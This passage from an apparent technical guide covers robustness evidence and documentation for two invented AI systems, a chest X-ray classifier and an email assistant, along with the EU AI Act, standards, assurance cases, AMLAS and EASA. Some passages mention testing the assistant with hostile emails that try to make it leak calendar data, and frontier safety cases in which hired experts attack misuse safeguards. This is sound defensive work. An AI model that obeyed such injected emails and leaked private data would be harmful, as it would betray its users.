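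At the design stage, the better targets are the small pieces of ordinary logic around the model. Consider the part of the assistant that decides whether a reply may go out. It keeps track of four facts: whether the draft contains calendar data, whether the user has approved it, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether it has gone. That makes 16 combinations. A model checker, a program that tries every sequence of events, can look for a path to the forbidden outcome, in which calendar data leaves in a text the user has not approved. It might return this one:

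1. The assistant drafts a reply with no calendar data.
2. The user approves it.
3. The assistant revises the draft and adds an appointment.
4. The assistant sends it, because the approval still stands.

The team fixes this by making any revision cancel the approval, then runs the checker again. A tester could easily miss this path because each step looks normal. The proof still depends on the labels being correct. If the assistant paraphrases an appointment and the software no longer recognises it as calendar data, the rule will let it through. The finished program also has to match the version the team checked.

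### Models that look equally good

The final model may behave differently from a pilot that passed its tests, even if both have the same accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Many different models can fit the training data equally well, and the ordinary test on held-out data (similar images set aside before training) does not distinguish between them. Small chance differences in training then determine which one the developers get.

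In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image models that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary held-out pictures and about 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. In another experiment, networks that detect diabetic eye disease performed about equally well on standard test images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The invented classifier is in a very similar situation with a new scanner.

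One pilot is not enough, because it cannot show how much performance varies with the random seed. If five pilots that differ only in seed perform very differently on a listed condition, the training plan does not reliably determine the system's behaviour under that condition. The team should then add data or a training method that addresses the condition, and include it in the tests they will use to choose the final model.

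*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result. It compared many models on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere, including new photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. On rescaled axes, the results often lay close to a straight line, so a model that did better on familiar data usually did better on unfamiliar data too. This pattern doesn't always hold, but where it does, a team could choose the pilot that is most accurate on familiar data.

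The relation was much weaker for tissue slides from different hospitals and for some artificial changes, such as certain kinds of noise. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common test collections for groups of images on which the relation reverses, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse. In some collections, these groups made up more than half of the images. Because the researchers looked specifically for such groups, their result shows that averages can hide reversals, but not how often a hospital will encounter one.

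Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in another paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that many test collections show the straight line because they don't penalise shortcuts. A test collection with few untreated patients, for example, would not penalise a classifier that relies on chest drains.

The findings on seeds and on the straight line are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from poor to excellent, and ordinary accuracy is informative over that range. D'Amour and colleagues compared models of nearly equal accuracy, which differ only by the scatter around the line. A team can use ordinary accuracy to discard weak candidates, but the last few will have similar accuracy, so it has to test those directly on the conditions it cares about.

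Pilot results may also not carry over to the final model, which will have more data, longer training and perhaps a different architecture. Any of these can change what the model relies on. The team can get some warning by training pilots on a quarter, a half and all of the available images. If a weakness shrinks as the data grow, the final data set may remove it. If it stays the same, more data of the same kind probably won't help.

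### A trial on the third scanner

The following trial of the invented classifier applies much of the above. The team trains five pilot models, identical except for the random seed, on images from scanners A and B, and tests them on new patients. The figures below are invented and cover only patients with a collapsed lung.

| Test images | Patients | Flagged by a typical pilot | Range across the five pilots |
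|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners A and B | 300 | 264 (88%) | 87% to 89% |
| Scanner C | 300 | 213 (71%) | 64% to 77% |

The typical pilot loses 17 points on scanner C, with a 95% range of about 11 to 23 points after allowing for chance differences between patients, so the drop is real. The five pilots' results also agree on scanners A and B but not on C, the pattern D'Amour and colleagues describe.

The scanner may not be the whole cause. Draft 24029-3 says that when a team compares two separate data sets, the main difference between them should be the one under study, but here the patients differ too. Suppose scanner C is in the emergency department, where 70% of the collapses are small, compared with 40% on A and B. On A and B, the pilot finds 76% of small collapses and 96% of large ones. With C's mix of patients, it would find 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 96% = 82%, even if the scanner made no difference.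 The size of the collapses therefore accounts for about 6 of the 17 points, leaving 11 unexplained.

Two further checks help to explain a drop in sensitivity on scanner C. The team can use the AUROC to see whether the pilot still ranks diseased images above healthy ones on C. If it does, the scores have only shifted downwards, and a separate flagging threshold for C may recover most of the lost sensitivity. Otherwise, the team can replace 100 of the training patients from scanners A and B with 100 from C, train a second set of pilots, and test them on the same 300 patients. If sensitivity on C rises to about 82%, the cause was a lack of training data from C. If it barely changes, 100 patients may be too few, or scanner C may not record enough detail.

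The trial is also worth repeating with A and then B as the unseen scanner, to check whether the drop is specific to C. This is a form of cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. The usual random split would not work because it would put images from all three scanners into every training set. If every unseen scanner causes a drop, the classifier should reject images from any scanner model it was not trained on.

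In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that their networks performed significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, so where pneumonia was more common at one hospital than another, they could use the image's source as a shortcut for predicting it.

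A large drop would justify setting a separate requirement for scanner C, putting off any promise to support it, and collecting more images from it before the team finalizes the data plan. The drop would not show that the finished classifier will lose 17 points on C, because that classifier will have trained on images from C. It would justify abandoning the architecture only if another architecture did clearly better in the same trial.

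A small drop would justify even less. With 300 patients in each group and sensitivity near 88%, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 5 points, so even if the pilot showed no drop, the true drop could be larger than the 3 points the team allows for noise. The hospital should still collect the images from scanner C.

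## What the records must contain

The trial on scanner C is useful only if the people who later build and test the classifier know about it. The engineer who ran it may have left by then, and a tester couldn't work out from a slide that reads "C needs work" which images the pilot used or how large a drop the team had agreed to accept. A tester should be able to find both in the records without asking anyone.

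### The documents and what makes each adequate

A complete file covers nine subjects. The gaps in the last column come from the two invented examples, the X-ray classifier and the email assistant.

| Document | Adequate if | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and domain of use | Every attribute has a limit, a reason for it, and a rule for inputs beyond it | "Adult chest X-rays", with no rule for a missing age |
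| Risk and threat analysis | Each entry describes who could come to harm and how, and the analysts state what they left out | Nobody considered calendar invitations |
| Requirements with thresholds | A tester could run the test without asking questions, and the date shows that the threshold came first | "Robust to noise" |
| Architecture and reasons | Each main choice has a reason and the assumption behind it | A diagram with no reasons |
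| Measures considered and rejected | Each has a reason for rejection and a condition for reopening the question | No such list |
| Trial results | They include the data, model version, number of cases, spread between runs, and failed runs | "The pilot did well" |
| Test plan | It gives sample sizes, the source of the test data, and what happens after a failure | No images held back for a second test |
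| Residual risks | Each has an estimated size and a named person who accepts it | "Low" |
| Decision | It gives the outcome, conditions, date, and any reviewer's dissent | Minutes that say "discussed" |

These records don't have to be nine separate files. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for AI providers, defines documented information as information that an organisation controls and maintains, in any format or medium. A spreadsheet with dated entries and a folder of trial results could be enough for a small team.

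Teams skip the list of rejected measures more often than any other record, because it describes work they did not use. Without it, someone will propose the same measure again a year later, or fail to notice that the reason for rejecting it no longer applies. For the invented classifier, an entry might say that the team rejected adversarial training because it could make the classifier miss 4 to 24 more patients a day, and few attackers could reach the X-rays. It would also say that the team will reconsider if the hospital starts accepting images uploaded from outside. Such entries have a formal use under prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the standard lets a provider use another measure, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

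Trial results mislead most easily when some are left out. If the file contained only the best of the five invented pilots on scanner C, a reader would see a drop of about 11 points compared with the other scanners, although the drop in a typical pilot was 17.

For the assistant, the record of each result must also include the version of the prompt that the testers used, since adding one sentence to the prompt could invalidate a whole set of hostile-email tests. ETSI require developers to keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts. They also recommend logging every change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developers give the model.

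An entry for a residual risk should be specific enough that someone could refuse the risk. "Some collapsed lungs may be missed" is too vague. A better entry would be "At 92% sensitivity, and with 200 collapsed lungs a day, about 16 patients a day will wait in the ordinary queue without a flag." The hospital's medical director can accept or reject that risk, and the developers should not accept it on the hospital's behalf.

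### One complete traceability row

Traceability means recording the links from each risk to its requirement, measure, test and result. At the design stage there is no result yet, so the row for each risk ends with a planned test and what the team does not yet know. Here is an invented row for the classifier, shown vertically to fit the page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Images come from scanner C, which supplies a tenth of the collapsed-lung cases |
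| Risk | The classifier misses more collapsed lungs on C, and those patients wait longer. In the pilot, sensitivity was 88% on A and B and 71% on C |
| Requirement | Sensitivity on C above 89%, shown at 95% confidence |
| Measure | Collect 280 more training cases of patients in bed on C, and set a separate flagging threshold for C if the scores have only shifted |
| Planned test | 620 new patients with a collapsed lung on C. The classifier passes if it flags at least 565 |
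| Owner | The data lead collects the cases, the test lead runs the test, and a senior radiologist approves the limit |
| Open question | Does C record enough detail? The data lead reports by week 6, after a second set of pilots that includes 100 patients from C |

A reader can check the figures in this row. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 89% would flag 565 or more of the 620 patients about 5% of the time, which matches the stated confidence. One that reaches the planned 92% would pass about 81% of the time, so a satisfactory classifier has roughly a one-in-five chance of failing. Scanner C images about 20 collapsed lungs a day, so the test needs a month of scans in addition to those used for training. The schedule has to allow for that month, and a reader can use the row to check whether it does.

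An inadequate row for the same risk reads "Scanner change: robustness considered." This may well be true, but a tester can't derive a test from it, nobody is responsible for it, and no later result could contradict it. It also leaves out the pilot's 17-point drop, which the writer must have known about.

Reviewers can check the links in both directions, by picking a risk and seeing whether it leads to a test, or by picking a measure and asking which risk it addresses. A measure that isn't linked to any risk may be harmless, such as a general habit of the engineers, or it may be left over from an earlier design and reduce accuracy for no benefit.

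The links also help when something changes. If the team gives scanner C its own flagging threshold, the classifier will find more collapsed lungs in that scanner's images but also raise more false alarms. The row on false alarms should therefore refer to the same threshold, so that whoever changes it sees that two tests need repeating.

### The decision and its conditions

The reviewers approve the design, approve it with conditions, or return it for redesign.

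They can approve a design if no finding blocks it, every important risk has a complete row, and no answer to the remaining questions would change the design. Approval lets the team build the system, but no one may use it on patients or real mail yet, because the finished system still has to pass its tests.

Approval with conditions suits a design with a few open questions that the team knows how to settle. Each condition needs an action, an owner, a deadline, the result that would satisfy it, and a consequence if that result does not come. For the invented classifier, the decision might read:

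*Approved for scanners A and B. Images from scanner C go to the ordinary queue until the second set of pilots is complete. If sensitivity on C is still below 80%, the design returns to the reviewers. Until then, nobody may promise the hospital that C will be supported.*

The last sentence matters because teams tend to keep working while a condition is open. For example, if failing a condition would mean changing the image size, the team should not order hardware for the current size while that condition is open. When most of the remaining work depends on an open condition, it is more honest to return the design.

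Reviewers return a design when a serious risk has no suitable measure, or when the evidence suggests that the planned architecture can't meet a requirement. For example, if the stand-in program that obeys every instruction sends an appointment from the assistant's test mailbox to a stranger, the limits around the model have failed. A promise to choose a more resistant model wouldn't fix them. The reviewers should state what would satisfy them, such as a revised design in which the same program leaks nothing. Otherwise the team may resubmit the same design with a longer explanation.

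Organisations are likely to overuse conditional approval because it disappoints nobody and is therefore the easiest decision to reach in a meeting. One safeguard is to start each later review with the list of unmet conditions and send the system back for redesign if any of their deadlines have passed. Approvals should also lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance when the hospital replaces a scanner or the vendor retires the language model.

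### What the EU AI Act requires

Most organisations can choose how to keep these records. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, part of the file is a legal duty. The provisions that matter most for robustness are these:

| Provision | What the provider must do | Design-stage records that help |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date | The whole file |
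| Article 15 | Design the system for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life | Requirements, measures and trial results |
| Article 17 | Run a documented quality management system, including procedures for design control, design verification and testing | The review procedure and the decision |
| Annex IV | Include, among other things, the main design choices with their reasons and assumptions, any trade-offs, the architecture, the data, the robustness metrics, and dated and signed test reports | Architecture, rejected measures, thresholds and test plan |

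Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The means it mentions include backup and fail-safe plans. It also covers attacks, including poisoned data and adversarial examples. Since the article sets no numerical thresholds, the provider has to show that the ones it chooses are appropriate.

Providers would do better to write the documentation during design, although Article 11 requires it only by the time of sale or first use. Annex IV requires them to explain their design choices and assumptions, and few people can accurately reconstruct, two years later, why they chose an architecture or what they assumed about the scanners. An account written after the tests will also tend to make every choice look deliberate. Providers must then keep the documentation for ten years, which is longer than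 many engineers stay in one job.

These duties don't yet apply. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list late standards and late national arrangements for assessment as reasons the burden on providers was heavier than expected. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Guides from before the amendment still give the old dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

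The invented classifier would probably be in the August 2028 group, because medical software that helps with diagnosis usually needs assessment by an outside body. Its maker would not need a second quality system because, according to the European Union, a provider that already has one under medical-device law can add the AI Act's requirements to it. The amendment also lets all small and medium-sized providers use simplified quality management, previously open only to the smallest firms.

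The email assistant is probably not high-risk, so Articles 11, 15 and 17 would not apply to it. Its developers still have to consider the Act's transparency rules. Mills notes that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026, and an assistant that replies to strangers could fall under it.

### The state of the European standards

A provider can meet the Act's requirements in its own way, but following a harmonised standard makes compliance easier to demonstrate. If a system complies with a standard that the EU has referenced in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, authorities would then have to prove that the system does not comply.

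By December 2026, one of the three standards most relevant to these records had reached that point.

EN 18286:2026 covers quality management, the subject of Article 17. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and it came out in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. Some catalogue pages still list it as unpublished, so teams should check the date of any page they rely on.

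prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC sent it to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, with a warning that it may change without notice and that nobody should call it a European Standard. It already has a full clause on documentation, with separate headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use. A team could sensibly use those headings now for its security records, but should not claim compliance.

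The standard for robustness is the furthest behind. Older pages list robustness with accuracy in EN 18229-2, but it now has its own part, EN 18229-5. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long providers may have to wait. It took a year to go from a draft for comment, in October 2025, to a reference in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft of the robustness part would have to be out this month to be in force by December 2027, or by August 2027 to meet the classifier's deadline in August 2028. The older text on robustness may speed up the work, but a provider should still plan to justify its robustness thresholds without a harmonised standard, at least at first.

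Conformity with EN 18286 won't fill the gap. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the quality management requirements, but its classifier could still fail on scanner C.

### Documentary checks in other frameworks

Three further frameworks are finished and available, and all three are voluntary.

ETSI's EN 304 223, the security standard discussed earlier, requires developers to document the problem they want to solve, the security risks and their plans for reducing them before deciding to build a system. They must also keep an audit trail of the design and their maintenance plans. But the standard only recommends including the information most useful to a robustness reviewer, such as intended scope, limitations and potential failure modes. A developer could therefore comply with an audit trail that omits how the system might fail. Countries had until 30 September 2026 to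 adopt the standard nationally and withdraw conflicting ones, but this doesn't make it law. Its requirements bind only those who choose to follow it or agree to it in a contract.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers the same topics. Its controls include requirements and specification, documentation of design and development, verification and validation, technical documentation, and event logs. An organisation may leave out a control if it gives a reason. The European Commission says that the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system that the AI Act requires, which is why the Commission asked for EN 18286. Some of the many companies that already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may nevertheless expect the standard to cover the Act as well.

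Singapore's framework is the most like a checklist. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists desired outcomes for each of 11 principles, along with processes for reaching them and the evidence that would document each process. Of its 106 checks, 10 concern robustness and 14 security. Since May 2025 it has covered generative AI as well as older kinds. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* matches an earlier version of the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, and places that version's five robustness items under data, development processes and the system life cycle. A company that uses both frameworks can reuse much of its evidence, although it should check the item numbers against the newer version.

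| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Main documentary check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Does the technical documentation show that the system complies? |
| EN 18286:2026 | Voluntary, and gives a presumption of conformity on quality management | Does the provider have and follow the required procedures? |
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Is there an audit trail for the design, models, data and prompts? |
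| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification available | Does the organisation apply each relevant control, or justify leaving it out? |
| AI Verify | Voluntary | Is there documentary evidence for each process? |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Has the provider recorded AI-specific threats, measures and tests? |
| EN 18229-5 | Project begun in August 2026 | Not yet settled |

For the invented classifier, the team could build its file around Annex IV, since that will become compulsory, and use ETSI's list of recommended contents for the security part. For the assistant, the ETSI standard alone is a reasonable base. In both cases the team has to add its own thresholds and traceability rows, because a file with poorly chosen limits can still pass the documentary checks of all these frameworks.

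### How complete real records are

Public documentation of AI systems is often sparse. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) looked at 14 AI radiology products certified for sale in Europe. They searched the makers' websites, scientific papers and a European device database for answers to 55 questions about development, validation, ethics and the limits of use. Each question scored one point for full information, half a point for partial information and zero for none. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, or 16 points out of 55. Information on training data and on limitations for deployment, which a hospital with a scanner like C would need, was among the most common omissions.

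The study shows how little a buyer could learn without asking. It doesn't show that the makers kept poor records, because they may have had much fuller files that only their certifiers saw.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern of omissions in a much larger study. They analysed 32,111 model cards, short documents that describe AI models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Many of these models come from students and hobbyists who have no duty to document them fully, and a section can be present and still be poor. But lack of time alone can't easily explain why developers describe training so much more often than limitations or evaluation. People seem to find it easier to write down what they did than what might go wrong, which is mostly what a robustness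 reviewer needs to know.

### Do records reward paperwork?

Critics of documentation duties argue that teams will work on whatever the auditor checks, and that an auditor can check documents far more easily than robustness. The frameworks give them some support. In the AI Verify Foundation's sample check for its transparency principle, the evidence is an in-house policy document, which a company can write in an afternoon without changing its system. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act concerns procedures, while work on the one on robustness has barely begun. Filling in forms also takes time that a small team could spend on trials.

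The critics are right about checks that only confirm a document exists, but their argument is much weaker against a record that could turn out to be wrong. To fill in the row for scanner C honestly, a team has to run a pilot, choose a limit and count the available patients, which is most of the work the critics want teams to do. If the team invents the numbers, the later test on 620 patients may expose this.

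Reviewers can also check sooner, by choosing a few rows at random and asking the team to reproduce them from the stored data. Suppose the team can't reproduce a claim in 8 of 40 rows. A random sample of five rows has a 69% chance of including at least one of those 8, and a sample of ten has a 92% chance. Rerunning a small pilot or recounting the images from one scanner takes hours rather than weeks. A team that expects such a check also has good reason to write only what it can support.

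Length is a poor target for these records, and limiting it may help. Forty rows at half an hour each take 20 hours to write, which most projects have time for. A 300-page file will take longer, and few reviewers will read it closely. An organisation can also count how often a review leads to a design change. If twenty reviews in a row changed nothing, the designs may have been unusually good, or the reviewers may have checked only that the documents existed. Reproducing a few results from those files would help show which.

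## How design evidence supports later assurance

When the hypothetical classifier is finished, the hospital has to decide whether to use it on patients. By then it has pilot results, review findings and test reports from many people, and a reader can't easily tell whether together they justify trusting the system. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from this evidence to a conclusion about the system, so that others can check it. When the conclusion is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

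### The parts of an assurance case

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a safety case as a body of evidence with a clear argument for a claim about a system in a particular setting. It has these parts:

- The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the classifier flags more than 89% of collapsed lungs on scanner C".
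- The context is the setting in which the claim is meant to hold, including the patients, the scanners and the hospital. Outside it, the argument no longer applies.
- The evidence consists of test results, analyses, reviews and calculations.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a test on last month's patients supports a claim about next year's only if there is reason to expect similar patients.
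- An assumption is something the argument relies on but the team has not shown, such as that every image carries the right scanner name.
- A defeater is a reason the argument may fail.

Many teams draw the assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a symbol for claims that still need support. At the design stage, an accurate diagram will contain many of these symbols.

### A small case for scanner changes

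Suppose the team for the invented classifier makes this claim about adult chest X-rays at one hospital: "The classifier flags more than 89% of collapsed lungs on each of the three scanner models, and continues to do so after a scanner's software changes." The team splits the claim into five smaller ones and sorts the evidence for each. All the entries are invented.

| Supporting claim | Design evidence supports directly | Design evidence only predicts | Still to come |
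|---|---|---|---|
| 89% is an acceptable limit | A radiologist accepted six more missed patients a day than at 92% | About 2% of images will go on showing a collapsed lung | Operation: actual counts and delays |
| The training data cover all three scanners | The data plan lists patients by scanner and position | 280 more cases of patients in bed on C will be enough | Verification: counts in the final data |
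| Sensitivity is above 89% on every scanner | The pilots' 17-point drop shows that the risk on C is real | Training on images from C will close most of the gap | Verification: 620 new patients on C, and similar tests on A and B |
| Images from any other scanner go to a person | The rule is in the design and worked in the mock-up | Staff will open these images within 30 minutes | Validation: a trial during normal shifts |
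| Staff notice a scanner update before it harms patients | The maintenance contract requires notice of updates | A daily check of average brightness will reveal an unannounced one | Operation: the first real update |

The third row matters most to patients, but design evidence supports it least, because no one can tell whether the extra images from C helped without testing the finished classifier. Design evidence is much stronger for the fourth row, which concerns ordinary software.

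The team should then look for defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish three kinds, and the scanner case is open to all of them:

- One kind contradicts the claim itself. For example, the classifier might recognise chest drains, which a separate test on untreated patients would reveal.
- Another casts doubt on the evidence. If the 620 test patients all come from one month, they may include few of the winter's sickest patients. A second sample from another season would help.
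- The third breaks the link between evidence and claim. After a software update, scanner C still reports the same model name, so the classifier accepts its images although the test no longer covers them. The remedy is to record the scanner's software version and have the classifier decline images from an untested one.

The last one changes the design. If the team had waited until after the test to write the assurance case, it might have discovered only then that the planned metadata had no field for the software version.

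### AMLAS, from hazards to deployment

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a case alongside the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version, and the 2025 paper describes the current one. AMLAS provides argument templates for six stages. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

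Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs.

| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Works out what the whole system's safety requires of the component | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into measurable performance and robustness | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
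| 3. Data | Checks that data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that British roads don't use, and add artificial heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Records each choice and tests candidate models | Choose the best balance between missed signs and false detections |
| 5. Verification | Has independent people test the model on difficult new data | Find the level of fog at which precision falls below 0.90 |
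| 6. Deployment | Checks the model on its real hardware and plans monitoring | Rerun the tests after storing the model's weights at lower precision |

When a model fails at a late stage, the team can look for the cause in an earlier one. For example, if the model fails in light fog, the team can check whether the robustness requirement was wrong or the data contained too little fog.

The step from stage 1 to stage 2 deserves the closest review. Mean average precision combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct and the accuracy of their positions into one number. A model could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs if it did well on the other two measures. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the team to show that the number satisfies each of the original safety requirements. Overall accuracy would pose the same problem for the classifier, which could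 score well while missing collapsed lungs because most of its images show none.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it suits the classifier, but it was not written for large language models. England's National Health Service has published supplementary guidance for using AMLAS in healthcare. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge open questions, such as how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements, and their evidence for the method comes mostly from case studies.

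### Learning assurance in aviation

The Concept Paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists objectives that a company should meet before EASA approves a system containing machine learning. EASA calls the part about data and training "learning assurance" and draws the process as a W. The team first trains a model and verifies it, then converts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verifies it again.

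EASA published Issue 02 of the paper in March 2024. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) took comments on the proposal until 12 August. EASA is also preparing formal rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The matching industry standard, ED-324, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives its target date as 31 December 2026.

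Issue 02 asks for more numerical evidence than AMLAS does. One objective is a limit on how much worse a model may perform in use than in development. EASA gives this example of such a limit, called a generalisation bound:

gap < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures the complexity of the family of models, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. With 100,000 images, a *d* of 10,000 and a *δ* of 5%, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Large networks can have a much higher *d*. EASA acknowledges the problem and allows bounds that use test data instead. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard bound limits the gap between measured and true error to about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, however complex the model is, but the team can calculate this bound only after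 training.

Testing also has to cover the whole domain of use. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical tests alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a large input space. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking that each contains data and that the system behaves stably there, but *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls completeness a significant hurdle when there are many attributes. Ten attributes with five ranges each give nearly 9.8 million boxes. For measuring performance, EASA asks in Issue 02 for coverage of every pair of attributes, which is more practical, as in the pairwise tests described earlier.

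Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives, so a company still has to work these out. They offer a way to derive the model's domain of use from that of the whole system. They say this method covers only some of the objectives and can't produce a complete assurance case.

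For the invented classifier, AMLAS provides the better outline, because a hospital needs an argument it can follow. The team could still adopt two of EASA's practices. It could verify the model again after converting it for the hospital's hardware, and finish by checking that the tests covered every requirement and that someone has explained every unexpected result.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

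Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also adopted safety cases. Because people can use these models for almost anything, the top claim is broader than it would be for a stop-sign detector. It is usually that releasing the model won't create an unacceptable risk of some severe harm, either because the model lacks the necessary ability or because safeguards prevent misuse.

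*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who hires experts to attack its safeguards and measures the effort they need. The developer then estimates how many attackers this effort would deter, and updates the estimate after release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues examine an argument that a model can't give significant help with cyberattacks. They find it hard to express their confidence as a number, but trying to do so helped improve the case.

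Design evidence plays a smaller part in these cases than in AMLAS, because a developer can't reliably tell from the plan what a new general-purpose model will be able to do. Most of the evidence has to come from the trained model.

The invented email assistant falls between the two. It has a defined task, but it runs on a general-purpose model and faces deliberate attacks. A measure of the effort an attack takes suits it better than a failure rate, for example "a skilled attacker with a test account needs more than 40 hours to obtain one private appointment". The earlier trial with the obedient stand-in program could support an even stronger claim, because a good result holds for any model the team buys.

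### How design evidence affects later confidence

Suppose the finished classifier passes the rotation test described earlier, with no flips in 299 images, and the hospital wants to know how likely it is that *this* classifier has a low flip rate. The hospital needs a prior, which is its confidence before the test that the flip rate is low. Most of the information for a prior comes from the design stage.

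To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the true rate is either 0.1% or 1%. The chances of 299 passes in a row are then

0.999²⁹⁹ = 0.7414 and 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

If good design evidence gave the hospital 90% confidence in the lower rate, Bayes' rule gives

(0.9 × 0.7414) / (0.9 × 0.7414 + 0.1 × 0.0495) = 0.6673 / 0.6722 ≈ 99%

With weak design evidence and 50% confidence, the result is

(0.5 × 0.7414) / (0.5 × 0.7414 + 0.5 × 0.0495) = 0.3707 / 0.3955 ≈ 94%

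The same test therefore leaves less than 1% doubt in one case and about 6% in the other. Poor results at the design stage also lower the final confidence. If the pilots' answers had often changed on rotated images and the hospital had started at 20% confidence, it would end at only 79%.

Good design evidence can also reduce the number of tests needed. To reach 99% confidence, a hospital that starts at 90% needs 265 images without a flip, and one that starts at 50% needs 508. Design work that justified the higher starting confidence would therefore save about 240 test images. That matters little when the tests use rotated X-rays, but a lot if each test needs a patient with a collapsed lung on scanner C.

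### Why the prior is hard to justify

A team would find it difficult to justify a prior of 90% rather than 70%. The best basis would be a track record. Suppose 20 earlier classifiers passed similar design reviews and 18 of them had low flip rates. That is 90%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Few teams have even 20 comparable projects, and pilots are a weak guide to the finished model. A team can also count the same evidence twice if it raises its prior after a trial on certain images and then reuses those images in the final test.

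Assuming only two possible rates is worse, because it rules out a flip rate of 0.2% or 0.5% without evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. Its users state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%". They then consider every prior that fits this statement and report the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues laid the groundwork in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

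In this example, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at 0.1%, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10% at the lowest rate that would make the hospital's claim false, because that rate is the hardest to distinguish from 0.1% by testing.

| Claim about the flip rate | Lowest confidence after 299 passes |
|---|---|
| At most 0.1% | 90% |
| Below 0.3% | 94% |
| Below 1% | 99% |

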